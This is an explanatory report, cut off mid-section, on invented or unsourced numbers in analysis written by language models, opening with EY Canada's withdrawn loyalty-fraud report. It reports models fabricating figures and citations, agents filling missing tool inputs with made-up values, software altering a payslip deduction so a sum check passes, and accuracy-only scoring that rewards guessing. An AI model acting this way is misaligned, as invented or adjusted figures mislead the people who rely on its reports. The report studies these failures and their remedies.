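# Unsourced numbers in analysis written by language models

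## What an unsourced number is

An unsourced number is a figure in an analysis that the reader cannot trace to a source, a calculation shown in the text or a declared estimate. People wrote such numbers long before computers did. The problem has grown because language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write precise-looking figures as easily as any other word. Companies and public bodies now use them to draft market reports, forecasts and cost estimates. Some of these figures are right, since "unverified" means only that nobody has yet matched a figure to a source.

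### The EY Canada report

A well-documented case is *Points of Attack* (2025), a 44-page report by the Canadian arm of the accounting and consulting firm Ernst & Young (EY) on fraud against customer loyalty programmes. EY withdrew it in May 2026 after GPTZero published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, which tried to trace every reference in the report. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and false references.

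EY put the global value of loyalty points at more than US$200 billion on page 4 and added that 30–50 per cent of these points go unused. On page 10 it gave the same US$200 billion as the value of the unredeemed points alone. GPTZero pointed out that if at most half of all points go unredeemed, US$200 billion of unredeemed points implies a total of at least US$400 billion. The two sentences could be consistent if both refer to points that customers have earned and not yet spent, some of which will lapse. EY's references do not resolve the discrepancy. Its reference table lists a Forbes article for the first version and a 2022 McKinsey report for the second, and GPTZero concluded that neither exists as listed, though a real Forbes article from 2020 uses the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy". GPTZero traced the McKinsey entry to a blog post on Financial IT, a financial technology site, which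 lists the same missing report and gives a third version of the figure, more than US$200 billion in points sitting idle each year.

Another statistic has a better source than the ones EY credited. On page 6 EY wrote that 72 per cent of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud, and credited Paystone, a payment processor. On page 11 it credited the same percentage to Forter, a fraud-prevention company. Neither source is in the reference table. GPTZero found the figure on both companies' pages and traced it to a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. The Fraud Practice's *Loyalty Fraud* dates the survey to 2015 and says the 72 per cent were loyalty programme managers who had experienced fraud. The figure is real but about a decade old, and EY applied it to programmes instead of managers. EY's web page on the same subject, *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards*, applies it to merchants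 without naming a source.

EY's executive summary also gives 150 to 180 days as the average time to detect loyalty fraud, with no source beside it. GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long loyalty fraud takes to detect, and shows all three citing EY's report in their answers.

GPTZero inferred that a language model wrote much of the report, partly from the kind of errors in it and partly from the company's own detector, which rated 72 per cent of the text as AI-written (the match with the fraud statistic is a coincidence). It judged 16 of the 27 references to be hallucinated, meaning made up by a model, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026). GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and few outsiders have repeated the work. The accounting news site Going Concern had planned its own check, but EY took the report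 down first, according to the site's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. Still, anyone with a copy can see the double use of US$200 billion and the missing references, whether or not a model wrote them. EY told The Indian Express that it had removed the report, was "reviewing the circumstances that led to this article's publication" and had not produced it for a client. It did not say in that reply whether its staff had used AI. KPMG withdrew one of its own studies a month later, according to The Indian Express's *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*.

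### Four kinds of figure

Any figure in an analysis is either sourced, derived, a labelled estimate or unsourced, and the unsourced figures that matter most here are invented inputs. Suppose a language model writes this about a town library:

> The library lent 120,000 books last year and opened on 300 days (annual report, pp. 2 and 4), which makes 400 loans a day. Next year's total will probably fall between 110,000 and 130,000, a judgement based on three years of little change. Each loan takes a member of staff three minutes, so lending takes 6,000 hours a year.

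| Figure | Kind | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 loans, 300 days | Sourced | Open the annual report and compare |
| 400 loans a day | Derived | Repeat the division |
| 110,000 to 130,000 loans | Labelled estimate | Judge the basis and the width of the range |
| Three minutes a loan | Invented input | Look for a source, or time some loans |

The 6,000 hours are a derived figure, and the arithmetic is correct, since 120,000 loans at three minutes each come to 360,000 minutes, or 6,000 hours. But the result is only as accurate as the three-minute figure. If someone timed the loans and found they took two minutes each, the total would drop to 4,000 hours.

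A reader cannot tell from the printed passage alone whether the model made up the three minutes or found the figure in a staff handbook and left out the reference. The term "unsourced number" covers both cases. The figure is an invented input only if the model made it up and then used it as data. To establish that, someone has to check what the model searched for, which pages it opened, and what it put into its calculations.

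Two other errors can look the same as an unsourced number in print. One is misquoting a source. EY wrote on page 6 that loyalty fraud had risen 89 per cent since 2019, and on page 11 that it had risen 89 per cent between 2018 and 2019, citing an index published by Forter. The index exists, and GPTZero found that it partly supports the wording on page 11. Readers can catch this kind of error by checking the source. Human journalists make it too. Consulting.ca reported the US$200 billion figure from the supposed McKinsey report as US$200 million. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, wrote that nearly three-quarters of EY's references were hallucinations, but the count was 16 out of 27, or 59 per cent.

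The other is the arithmetic error. If the library passage had given 40 loans a day, anyone could have found the mistake by redoing the division, without a source.

Comparing figures with their sources and redoing the arithmetic both fail to catch an invented input, because it has no source and the calculations that use it are still correct. The reviewer has to ask where each input came from, including those that look too ordinary to question. An invented figure can also come with an invented reference, so the reviewer must first check that any cited document exists.

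### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. The program picks one token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of internal values until the program predicts a very large collection of text well, and then train it further to give answers that people find useful. After the words "Each loan takes a member of staff", the model produces "three minutes" by the same procedure as the rest of the sentence. Its training text may have included a careful study of library desks or only many similar sentences, and the model's wording can be identical in either case.

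Retrieval places relevant documents in front of the model before it answers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a typical system for questions about scientific papers. Their software turns the question and each sentence of the papers into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. It then scores each sentence *S* against the question *Q* by cosine similarity, *Q*·*S* / (|*Q*||*S*|), which is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It adds key phrases from the twelve best sentences to the question and searches again, repeating this until it has 60 sentences. The model receives these sentences and the question, with an instruction to answer only from the sentences and to cite them. It then generates text as before. A figure in the retrieved sentences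 becomes much more probable because it is now in the text that the model is continuing, but the model can still produce a figure that is in none of them. When users asked about matters that the papers did not cover, the model often answered from its training despite its instructions.

An agent is a language model that works in several steps and uses tools such as search, files or code. An ordinary program runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a search query, and the program carries it out and adds the results to the model's working text. The model then writes its next command, which may be to open a page, save a note or run code. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a command. A deep research agent, which searches many sources and writes a long report from them, may repeat this loop many times. It often reads more than its working text can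 hold, so it condenses pages into notes and writes from the notes. The person who asked usually sees only the finished report.

### Why a wrong number is hard to notice

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built their system to study which errors experts notice. In a first round, two scientists asked it 68 questions about their own papers. The team found errors that included invented quantitative results, such as performance metrics and percentage differences that the papers did not support. In a second round, ten more scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each asked twelve questions about three of their own papers and commented aloud on the answers. All ten noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed wrong details in an otherwise sound answer, but only one remarked on invented numbers. The team then gave the scientists a checklist of error types.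 Using it, several more found made-up details in citations, but nobody else reported an invented number.

These are counts of experts who reported an error. The researchers did not establish how many invented numbers the second-round answers contained, and there may have been few. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, was small and already old, chosen because it could run on local machines, so the study is weak evidence about how often a current model invents a result. It is better evidence about readers, who in this case were especially well qualified to check the answers because each had written the papers in question.

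Two answers from the study suggest why readers miss wrong numbers. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the system named reflection, refraction and absorption among the processes at work. The expert objected that these are other processes and that such a device works by diffraction, as its name implies. Any specialist would know this. In another answer, the system reported that a simulation differed from other results by less than 2 per cent in one comparison and by as much as 16 per cent in another, where the paper had differences of 1 to 14 per cent. A difference of 16 per cent is physically possible, so a reader has to remember the true value or look it up to notice the error, and a figure of the expected size gives no reason to check.

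Other evidence mostly supports this. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 234 correction notices from *Nikkei*, a Japanese business newspaper with professional editors. About a third of them (79) concerned numbers, while 121 concerned wrong words and 30 concerned longer phrases. These counts include only errors that somebody eventually caught, so they cannot show whether editors miss numbers more often than words. Using another model as the checker is not obviously better. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on scientific manuscripts with 145 known errors. Qwen2.5-VL caught 1 to 3 per cent of the numeric contradictions, and Pixtral-Large caught 20 to 36 per cent, its second-best result for any type of error. Neither model noticed a single reversed trend. An instruction to verify raised the overall detection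 rate from 12.1 to 22.2 per cent. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, but contradictions are the easier case because both figures are on the page to compare, whereas nothing in the library passage contradicts the three minutes.

If neither a paper's author nor a second model can reliably spot an unsourced number by reading, it matters where the number came from and how much it changes the results a model calculates from it. The remaining question is which remedies work: requiring a citation for every figure, letting the model answer "could not verify", or treating each uncited figure as unverified until somebody has checked it.

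## Why a language model supplies a number it does not have

Language models supply missing numbers largely because of how developers train and test them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which it learns to give useful answers, both push it towards plausible inventions. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

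### Facts that follow no pattern

Some facts, such as spellings, follow rules that a model can learn from examples. Birthdays do not, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not seen in its training data. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A language model can infer little about the unit price of one firm's product from other firms' prices. Suppose a firm sells a valve for £4.20 and its price list is not in the training text. The text does contain thousands of other valve prices, from which the model learns that they range from £1.00 to £9.99, but nothing in it favours £4.20 over the other 899 amounts in that range. The model still writes a price at the point in a sentence where other writers put one. If it spreads its probability evenly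 across the range, it has a 1 in 900 chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by comparing writing with judging. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set *V* and a set of errors *E*, and let err be the total probability that the model gives to errors. Now set the model a judging test. Half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from *E*. Count a statement as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If err_judge is the share of items misjudged, then

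err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because an error that the model misclassifies as valid makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, at least twice as much. The opposite mistake is to give a valid statement too little probability. The term δ measures how far the model's total probability above the cut-off differs from that of the training source. If δ is small, the totals below the cut-off nearly match too, so the probability missing from valid statements must have gone to errors. Pretraining keeps δ small, because as long as a mismatch remains, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would improve the model's predictions.

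For the valve, *V* contains the true price and "I don't know", and *E* contains 899 wrong prices, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.002. If the model can judge prices no better than chance, err_judge is about a half and the error rate is close to 1. The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, so better data would not remove the problem. According to Kalai and colleagues, adding examples of "I don't know" to the text would not remove it either.

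The facts missing from a training collection are hard to count, but a method devised by Alan Turing can estimate them. The share of a sample's items that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A model can memorise a fact that appears only once, so these facts are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. They indicate how many other facts the training text lacks.

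The share of facts that appear once, *s*, only approximates the lower bound on the error rate. With *N* training examples, the full bound is *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates each, a 20 per cent share and 100 million examples give a lower bound of about 18 per cent, less δ. With 10,000 examples, the correction is larger than the share, so the bound falls below zero and is uninformative.

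This second theorem fits birthdays better than prices, because it treats each answer as random and independent of everything else. A valve's price depends on its size, its material and what competitors charge, and a model can learn those patterns, so its guess will often be of the right order of magnitude. The theorem also counts all wrong answers equally, even though a guess of £420 for the valve would ruin a cost estimate and a guess of £4.35, which is less than 4 per cent too high, may do it no harm.

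### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" when it lacks a price. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

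A penalty for errors changes the result. Suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A guess then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*. Both sides contain −*pt*, which cancels and leaves *p* > *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

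| Chance that the guess is right | Average score, accuracy only | Average score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 900 (the valve) | 0.001 | −3.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

(The 2025 preprint prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds. The *Nature* version has 3.)

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests used in influential public rankings. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading scale could still place an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details. They propose adding the penalty for a wrong answer to each question in existing tests, so that a model can adjust to it. Search tools do not change the incentive to guess, because accuracy scoring still favours a guess when a search fails to find the figure.

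Penalising wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With the 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would average −0.46 points a question and o4-mini −2.10. A model that always abstained would score zero, higher than either.

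In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues used the same questions to test how a simple safeguard scores when models are graded on accuracy. Each of four leading models answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed.

| Model | Right: one answer | Right: with the check | Wrong: one answer | Wrong: with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
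| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Each figure in the wrong-answer columns is derived by subtracting the score under a 1-point penalty from the accuracy. The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that chose its methods by accuracy alone would reject it.

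### What the argument proves

The lower bounds on a pretrained model's errors are theorems, and so is the result that guessing maximises accuracy. The claim that finished models keep guessing because of accuracy tests is a hypothesis. Kalai and colleagues support it with the survey of tests and the four-model experiment, but they did not train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare them. In a talk on the 2025 version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical".

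GPT-5-mini abstained on 63 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, so a company can train a model to abstain even while accuracy is still the usual headline figure. This counts somewhat against the strong form of the hypothesis. On the other side, *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which further training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining.

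Kalai and colleagues argue that language models need not always hallucinate, as some writers have concluded they must. They give the example of a program that answers from a fixed table and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never invents anything. Their bound applies to models that reproduce the probabilities of their training text, and post-training can move a model away from those probabilities. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no available answer. A model can avoid inventing answers to those questions only by abstaining.

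Other theorists have questioned what such proofs count as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 has no notion of truth based on meaning. In that framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it wrote a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. An error in this sense is closer to an unverified figure than to a false one. The 2025 paper instead uses an abstract set of errors, which can be either plausible falsehoods or statements the training text does not support. Its bound holds for both because the paper assumes that the training text is free of errors.

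Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Authors and libraries list published works in many places, so few works should appear only once in training text, yet models are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network, such as a language model, stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, a model may also misstate a figure that appeared many times in its training text.

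### Which digits a guess contains

The incentive to guess does not determine which of the 900 valve prices a model writes. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) studied one possible influence, how often each digit appears in training text. In many real collections of numbers, from populations to financial records, small first digits are much more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30 per cent for 1 and less than 5 per cent for 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar skew in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection that developers use to train open models.

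Shao and colleagues then built a test in which the correct answers contain each digit from 0 to 9 equally often. It has seven kinds of arithmetic task, such as multiplication, finding roots and continuing a sequence, with more than 1,000 examples of each. They gave it to six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12 per cent of all digits, compared with the 10 per cent expected from an unbiased model. The skew towards small digits was stronger in the first wrong digit of each incorrect answer.

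In one example that required almost no calculation, a small Llama model had to double the last term of a sequence that ended 2.95, 1.81, 8.26. It took 1.81 as the last term. When another sequence ended in 1.05, it chose the correct term.

Shao and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the models' layers, the successive stages that turn the text so far into a probability for each next token. The preference for small digits appeared mainly in the last few layers, and they traced it to a small group of units there. Disabling those units reduced the bias and corrected some of the wrong answers. This is better evidence of a cause than the match with Benford's law. That match is loose because the law concerns first digits, while the test counted digits in every position.

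The arithmetic questions all had a right answer that the model could calculate, and the models were small by current standards, so it is an extrapolation to say that the same bias shapes a guess at a missing price. Even if it does, it would hardly help a reviewer spot invented numbers, because real prices and quantities often skew towards small digits too.

### Whether the gap registers inside the model

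A model may write a number even when its internal calculations contain a sign that something is missing. Some evidence of such signs in pretrained models comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. Before the later stages of training, the probability the model assigned to an answer was close to how often answers with that probability were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model according to scores for its answers.

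Xiros and colleagues studied a case similar to a missing input, using 313 mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions made by removing essential information or adding a contradiction. A simple problem with information missing might read, "A bakery sells 40 loaves a day. How much money does it take in a week?" This can't be solved without the price of a loaf, so a model that gives an answer has to supply the price itself.

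They ran seven open models with 4 to 31 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and recorded their hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict one property from the hidden states. A "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable. A "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model's written response treated it as solvable. A larger language model judged how the responses treated the problem, and people checked its verdicts on 100 samples.

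Both kinds of probe worked on problems that were not in their training data. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The knowledge probes scored between 0.66 and 0.87, and the verbalization probes between 0.83 and 0.94. The two kinds also relied on different features of the hidden states, with a cosine similarity between 0.26 and 0.65.

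Xiros and colleagues then compared responses to unsolvable problems in which a model abstained with those in which it invented a solution. In all seven models, the verbalization probe's readings differed more between the two groups than the knowledge probe's did. A hint that a problem might be unsolvable also mainly affected the verbalization reading. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, the hint changed only the verbalization reading in 34.6 per cent of cases and only the knowledge reading in 6.6 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with almost equal shares (18.9 and 17.6 per cent).

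So in many cases the model writes a solution even though its hidden states contain the information that the problem has none. This does not show that the model knows of the gap in the way a person would, because Xiros and colleagues trained the knowledge probe on the true labels, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses when it writes. They cite a 2025 study in which Sanyal and colleagues altered hidden states along a similar solvability direction and the final answers stayed the same. The alterations made by Xiros and colleagues did improve abstention. The internal sign was faint for the weakest of the seven, at 0.66.

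If a model's hidden states contain some trace that it lacks a number, an explicit option to answer "could not verify" may be enough to get the model to report the gap. Without that trace, asking the model to be honest doesn't help, because it has no information about the gap to report.

### How often models fill a gap

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often models answer questions about things absent from their documents. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, used templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents, so that the correct answer to every question was certain. Some questions were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, and others were about an optional detail that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions to which a model gave a concrete answer.

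Roig's experiment covered 35 models and processed 172 billion tokens. Given 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model fabricated 1.19 per cent of the time, and other leading models did so 5 to 7 per cent of the time. Rates nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested exceeded 10 per cent, but Roig did not test some of the most reliable models at that length, including GLM 4.5, which fabricated less than 2 per cent of the time at 32,000 tokens.

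Skill at finding facts was a poor guide to restraint. These are results from one type of server at 32,000 tokens, with the models set to choose the most probable token each time:

| Model | All questions answered correctly | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.0% | 1.6% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 92.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 89.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.3% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.0% | 28.9% |

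The two Qwen models had almost the same overall accuracy, but one fabricated one and a half times as often as the other. Many users choose the setting in this table because they hope to get more factual answers. It gave the best overall accuracy in about 60 per cent of cases, but most models fabricated less at settings that allow more random variation.

All 35 models have published weights, so anyone can download and run them. They come from families such as Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Granite and MiniMax, and none is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Roig's absent details include names and other facts as well as numbers, so the rates don't measure invented numbers alone.

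Researchers who combine many medical studies in one review have to copy figures, such as the number of participants, out of each study, and some have used language models for this. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* surveyed publications up to 2024 that described their experience. Several teams reported that missing information and numerical data led models to hallucinate, and in one case models made up participant numbers. In another case, a team had trained models on randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. When the models were given other kinds of studies, they filled in details that a trial would have had.

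### Current frontier models

The most widely published hallucination figures for the strongest current models come from tests of general knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Its main index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives none for an abstention. This is the penalty rule above with *t* = 0.5. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The later *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Before that revision, GPT-6 Astra led the *AA-Omniscience* page with 44.

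A high index can hide a strong tendency to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines a separate hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. karozieminski's *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* lists rates from spring 2026 of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The calculation leaves out every question a model got right, so the first figure does not mean that 86 per cent of all GPT-5.5's answers were wrong.

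The hallucination rate of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, can be estimated from its other scores. It answers 68 per cent of the v1.1 questions correctly and has an index of 46. If the index still follows the 2025 formula and every answer is either right, wrong or an abstention, 22 per cent of its answers are wrong and 10 per cent are abstentions. Its hallucination rate would then be 22/32, or about 69 per cent, with a range of roughly 65 to 73 per cent after allowing for rounding. By this estimate, one of the most knowledgeable models available still guesses about two times in three when it does not have the answer.

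These questions all have answers, and a model fails when it cannot recall them. The figure an analyst needs is often not in any document, and developers' own tests come closer to that case. A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's guide to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic tests factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations". The input tests include prompts that refer to context the user never supplied, such as a missing attachment. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that the model handled 91.8 per cent of these prompts honestly, against 93.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 therefore failed on about one prompt in 12, and Mythos Preview on about one in 16. A single missing price in an otherwise complete set of documents is probably harder to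 notice than a missing attachment.

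## Where invented inputs enter an agent's work

Suppose a council officer asks an agent what the town library's lending desk costs each year, and gives it a folder with the annual report and some staff payslips. The agent has a costing tool that needs the number of loans per year, the minutes of staff time per loan and the hourly pay. An invented number can enter when the agent looks for these inputs, runs the tool, puts the result in a table, writes the report or, if it does so, hands parts of the job to other agents.

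### Calling a tool with a value missing

A tool's schema is a machine-readable list of the values it accepts, with some marked as required. To call the costing tool, the agent writes the tool's name and a value for each item on the list. In the request, the officer does not say how long a loan takes. The agent could ask, but the model writes a tool call token by token, like any other text, and it can fill in a 3 for the missing value as easily as it copies 120,000 from the annual report.

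In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) measured how often language models invent missing inputs. They gave nine models access to tools for imaging and biomedical research, then sent them 174 requests that each left out a required value. They tested each model with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the share of requests in which each model filled the gap with a value that appears nowhere in the request, calculated from the paper's counts.

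| Model | Invented the value, reasoning off | Invented the value, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.1% | 31.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 56.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.7% | 16.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B | 52.3% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 48.9% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 19.5% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 10.9% (lowest setting) | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.9% | 0% |

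The highest rate, 62.1 per cent, came from one model with reasoning off. Reasoning lowered the rate for eight of the nine models, usually by more than half. Two small models scored zero with reasoning on, but this is less impressive because they also made no call for 24 and 37 per cent of the requests that were complete.

All nine models have published weights and ran on a single workstation, and none is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. They had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company normally gives its agent) and were allowed only one reply, so they could not look anything up first. Tzanis and Klontzas counted a response as correct only if it called the right tool and left the missing value blank, so a model that sensibly asked the user for the value failed. This strict scoring helps to explain why no language model scored above 5.7 per cent on correct handling. It does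 not affect the table, which counts only values that a model wrote, including file paths and other settings as well as numbers.

Tzanis and Klontzas ran the comparison to test their own alternative, the "System 1 agent", which generates no text. Ordinary code turns each item in the schema into a multiple-choice question. For a number, the options are the numbers in the request, conversions of them, any values listed in the schema, and "not specified". A decision model gives each option a probability and makes the choice. If a required value is missing, the program asks the user for it. The six agents of this kind handled 86 to 94 per cent of the 174 requests correctly and invented nothing, since they cannot write a new value. In two to six cases each, they replaced a missing value with one that the request had given for something else. The design suits tool calls, where nearly every correct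 value is already in the request or the schema, but these agents cannot write the officer's report.

Sometimes the agent could look up the missing fact but does not. The library's staff handbook, for example, might give the time per loan. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed runs of an agent built on GPT-5-mini in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday applications such as email and shopping. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the main cause of each failure. In 11 runs, the agent acted without looking up a fact it needed. In 10 more, the agent already had the fact in its working text but acted against it. In one run, the agent had to delete a payment card from every application, but it deleted the card from one and assumed that no other application stored it. The sample cannot show how often agents guess, because it contains only failures and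 so excludes runs that succeeded because the guess was right.

The plain agent completed 42.0 per cent of the harder AppWorld tasks. Telling it to inspect the actual content before acting, instead of guessing, raised this to 54.2 per cent. The full ACCORD method adds a second agent, which can run its own lookups, to check each action that would change something, such as placing an order. This method reached 62.6 per cent. When the model had to criticise its own proposed actions without evidence from such lookups, the rate fell to 40.1 per cent, and Jiang and colleagues found that it often rejected actions because of its own false assumptions.

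Their checking agent could let invented inputs through, because its AppWorld instructions are to approve an action if it still cannot determine, after looking, whether the action is correct. If no document gives the time per loan, a checker with this rule would approve the three-minute figure.

### Copying figures out of documents

The agent next takes the hourly pay from the payslips. *LAVA* (2026), by Shu, Wang and colleagues at the Canadian bank BMO Financial Group, describes a system that checks payslips, tax forms and other documents in mortgage applications. The researchers use two errors on a sample payslip to show what can go wrong.

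The payslip lists five deductions for the year so far: 1,427.28, 4,683.88, 344.28, 660.50 and 617.50. These add up to 7,733.44, but the stated total is 7,633.44. A correct check would report the difference of 100. In the example, the software replaces 660.50 with an invented figure, 560.50, finds that the sum now matches the stated total, and passes the payslip.

In the second example, the payslip gives the end of the pay period, 15 October 2011, but no start. The software enters 14 October, the date of payment, as the start date. That date appears on the payslip, so a reviewer would have to read the label beside it, not just search for the date, to catch the error.

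Both are worked examples, written to explain what Shu and colleagues call the factual hallucination rate. An answer counts as hallucinated if it uses any evidence that experts had not marked as correct, or if its formula is not equivalent to the correct one. They measured this rate on about 1,000 real documents, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout. The comparison system in the table received the same cleaned-up text as LAVA but had neither the layout markup nor the separate reasoning steps.

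| Type of check | Factual hallucination, comparison system | Factual hallucination, LAVA | Numerical errors, LAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a field | 1% | 1% | not applicable |
| Applying a conditional rule | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Several steps of logic | 30% | 18% | 10% |
| Simple arithmetic | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Arithmetic with extra conditions | 15% | 5% | 0% |

For arithmetic checks, the model in LAVA writes only the formula, and a calculator works out the answer. A second model compares the formula with the rule and sends it back if they do not match. Numerical errors fell to zero on both types of arithmetic check, but 3 per cent of answers on one type and 5 per cent on the other still contained unsupported evidence or a wrong formula. A calculator would not catch the altered deduction, because 1,427.28 + 4,683.88 + 344.28 + 560.50 + 617.50 does equal 7,633.44.

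LAVA's prompts also tell the model not to make up values. This may have helped, but Shu and colleagues did not test the system without the instruction, and by their measure 18 per cent of the answers that needed several steps of logic were still hallucinated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is well behind current models, so a new system would probably have lower rates. The difference between the two kinds of error is more likely to last, because it depends on what a calculator can check.

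### Rewriting a tool's output

Even if the costing tool receives the right inputs and returns the right results, the officer will usually see them in a table that the model has retyped, generating each cell as new text.

In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Hoang measured what changes in this step, using a travel agent in commercial use. Hoang saved real flight data from two search services, so that the correct value of every field was known, and gave the model the list of flights with a fixed instruction on how to present it. Hoang ran 50 queries under each of four conditions, for a total of 200 trials.

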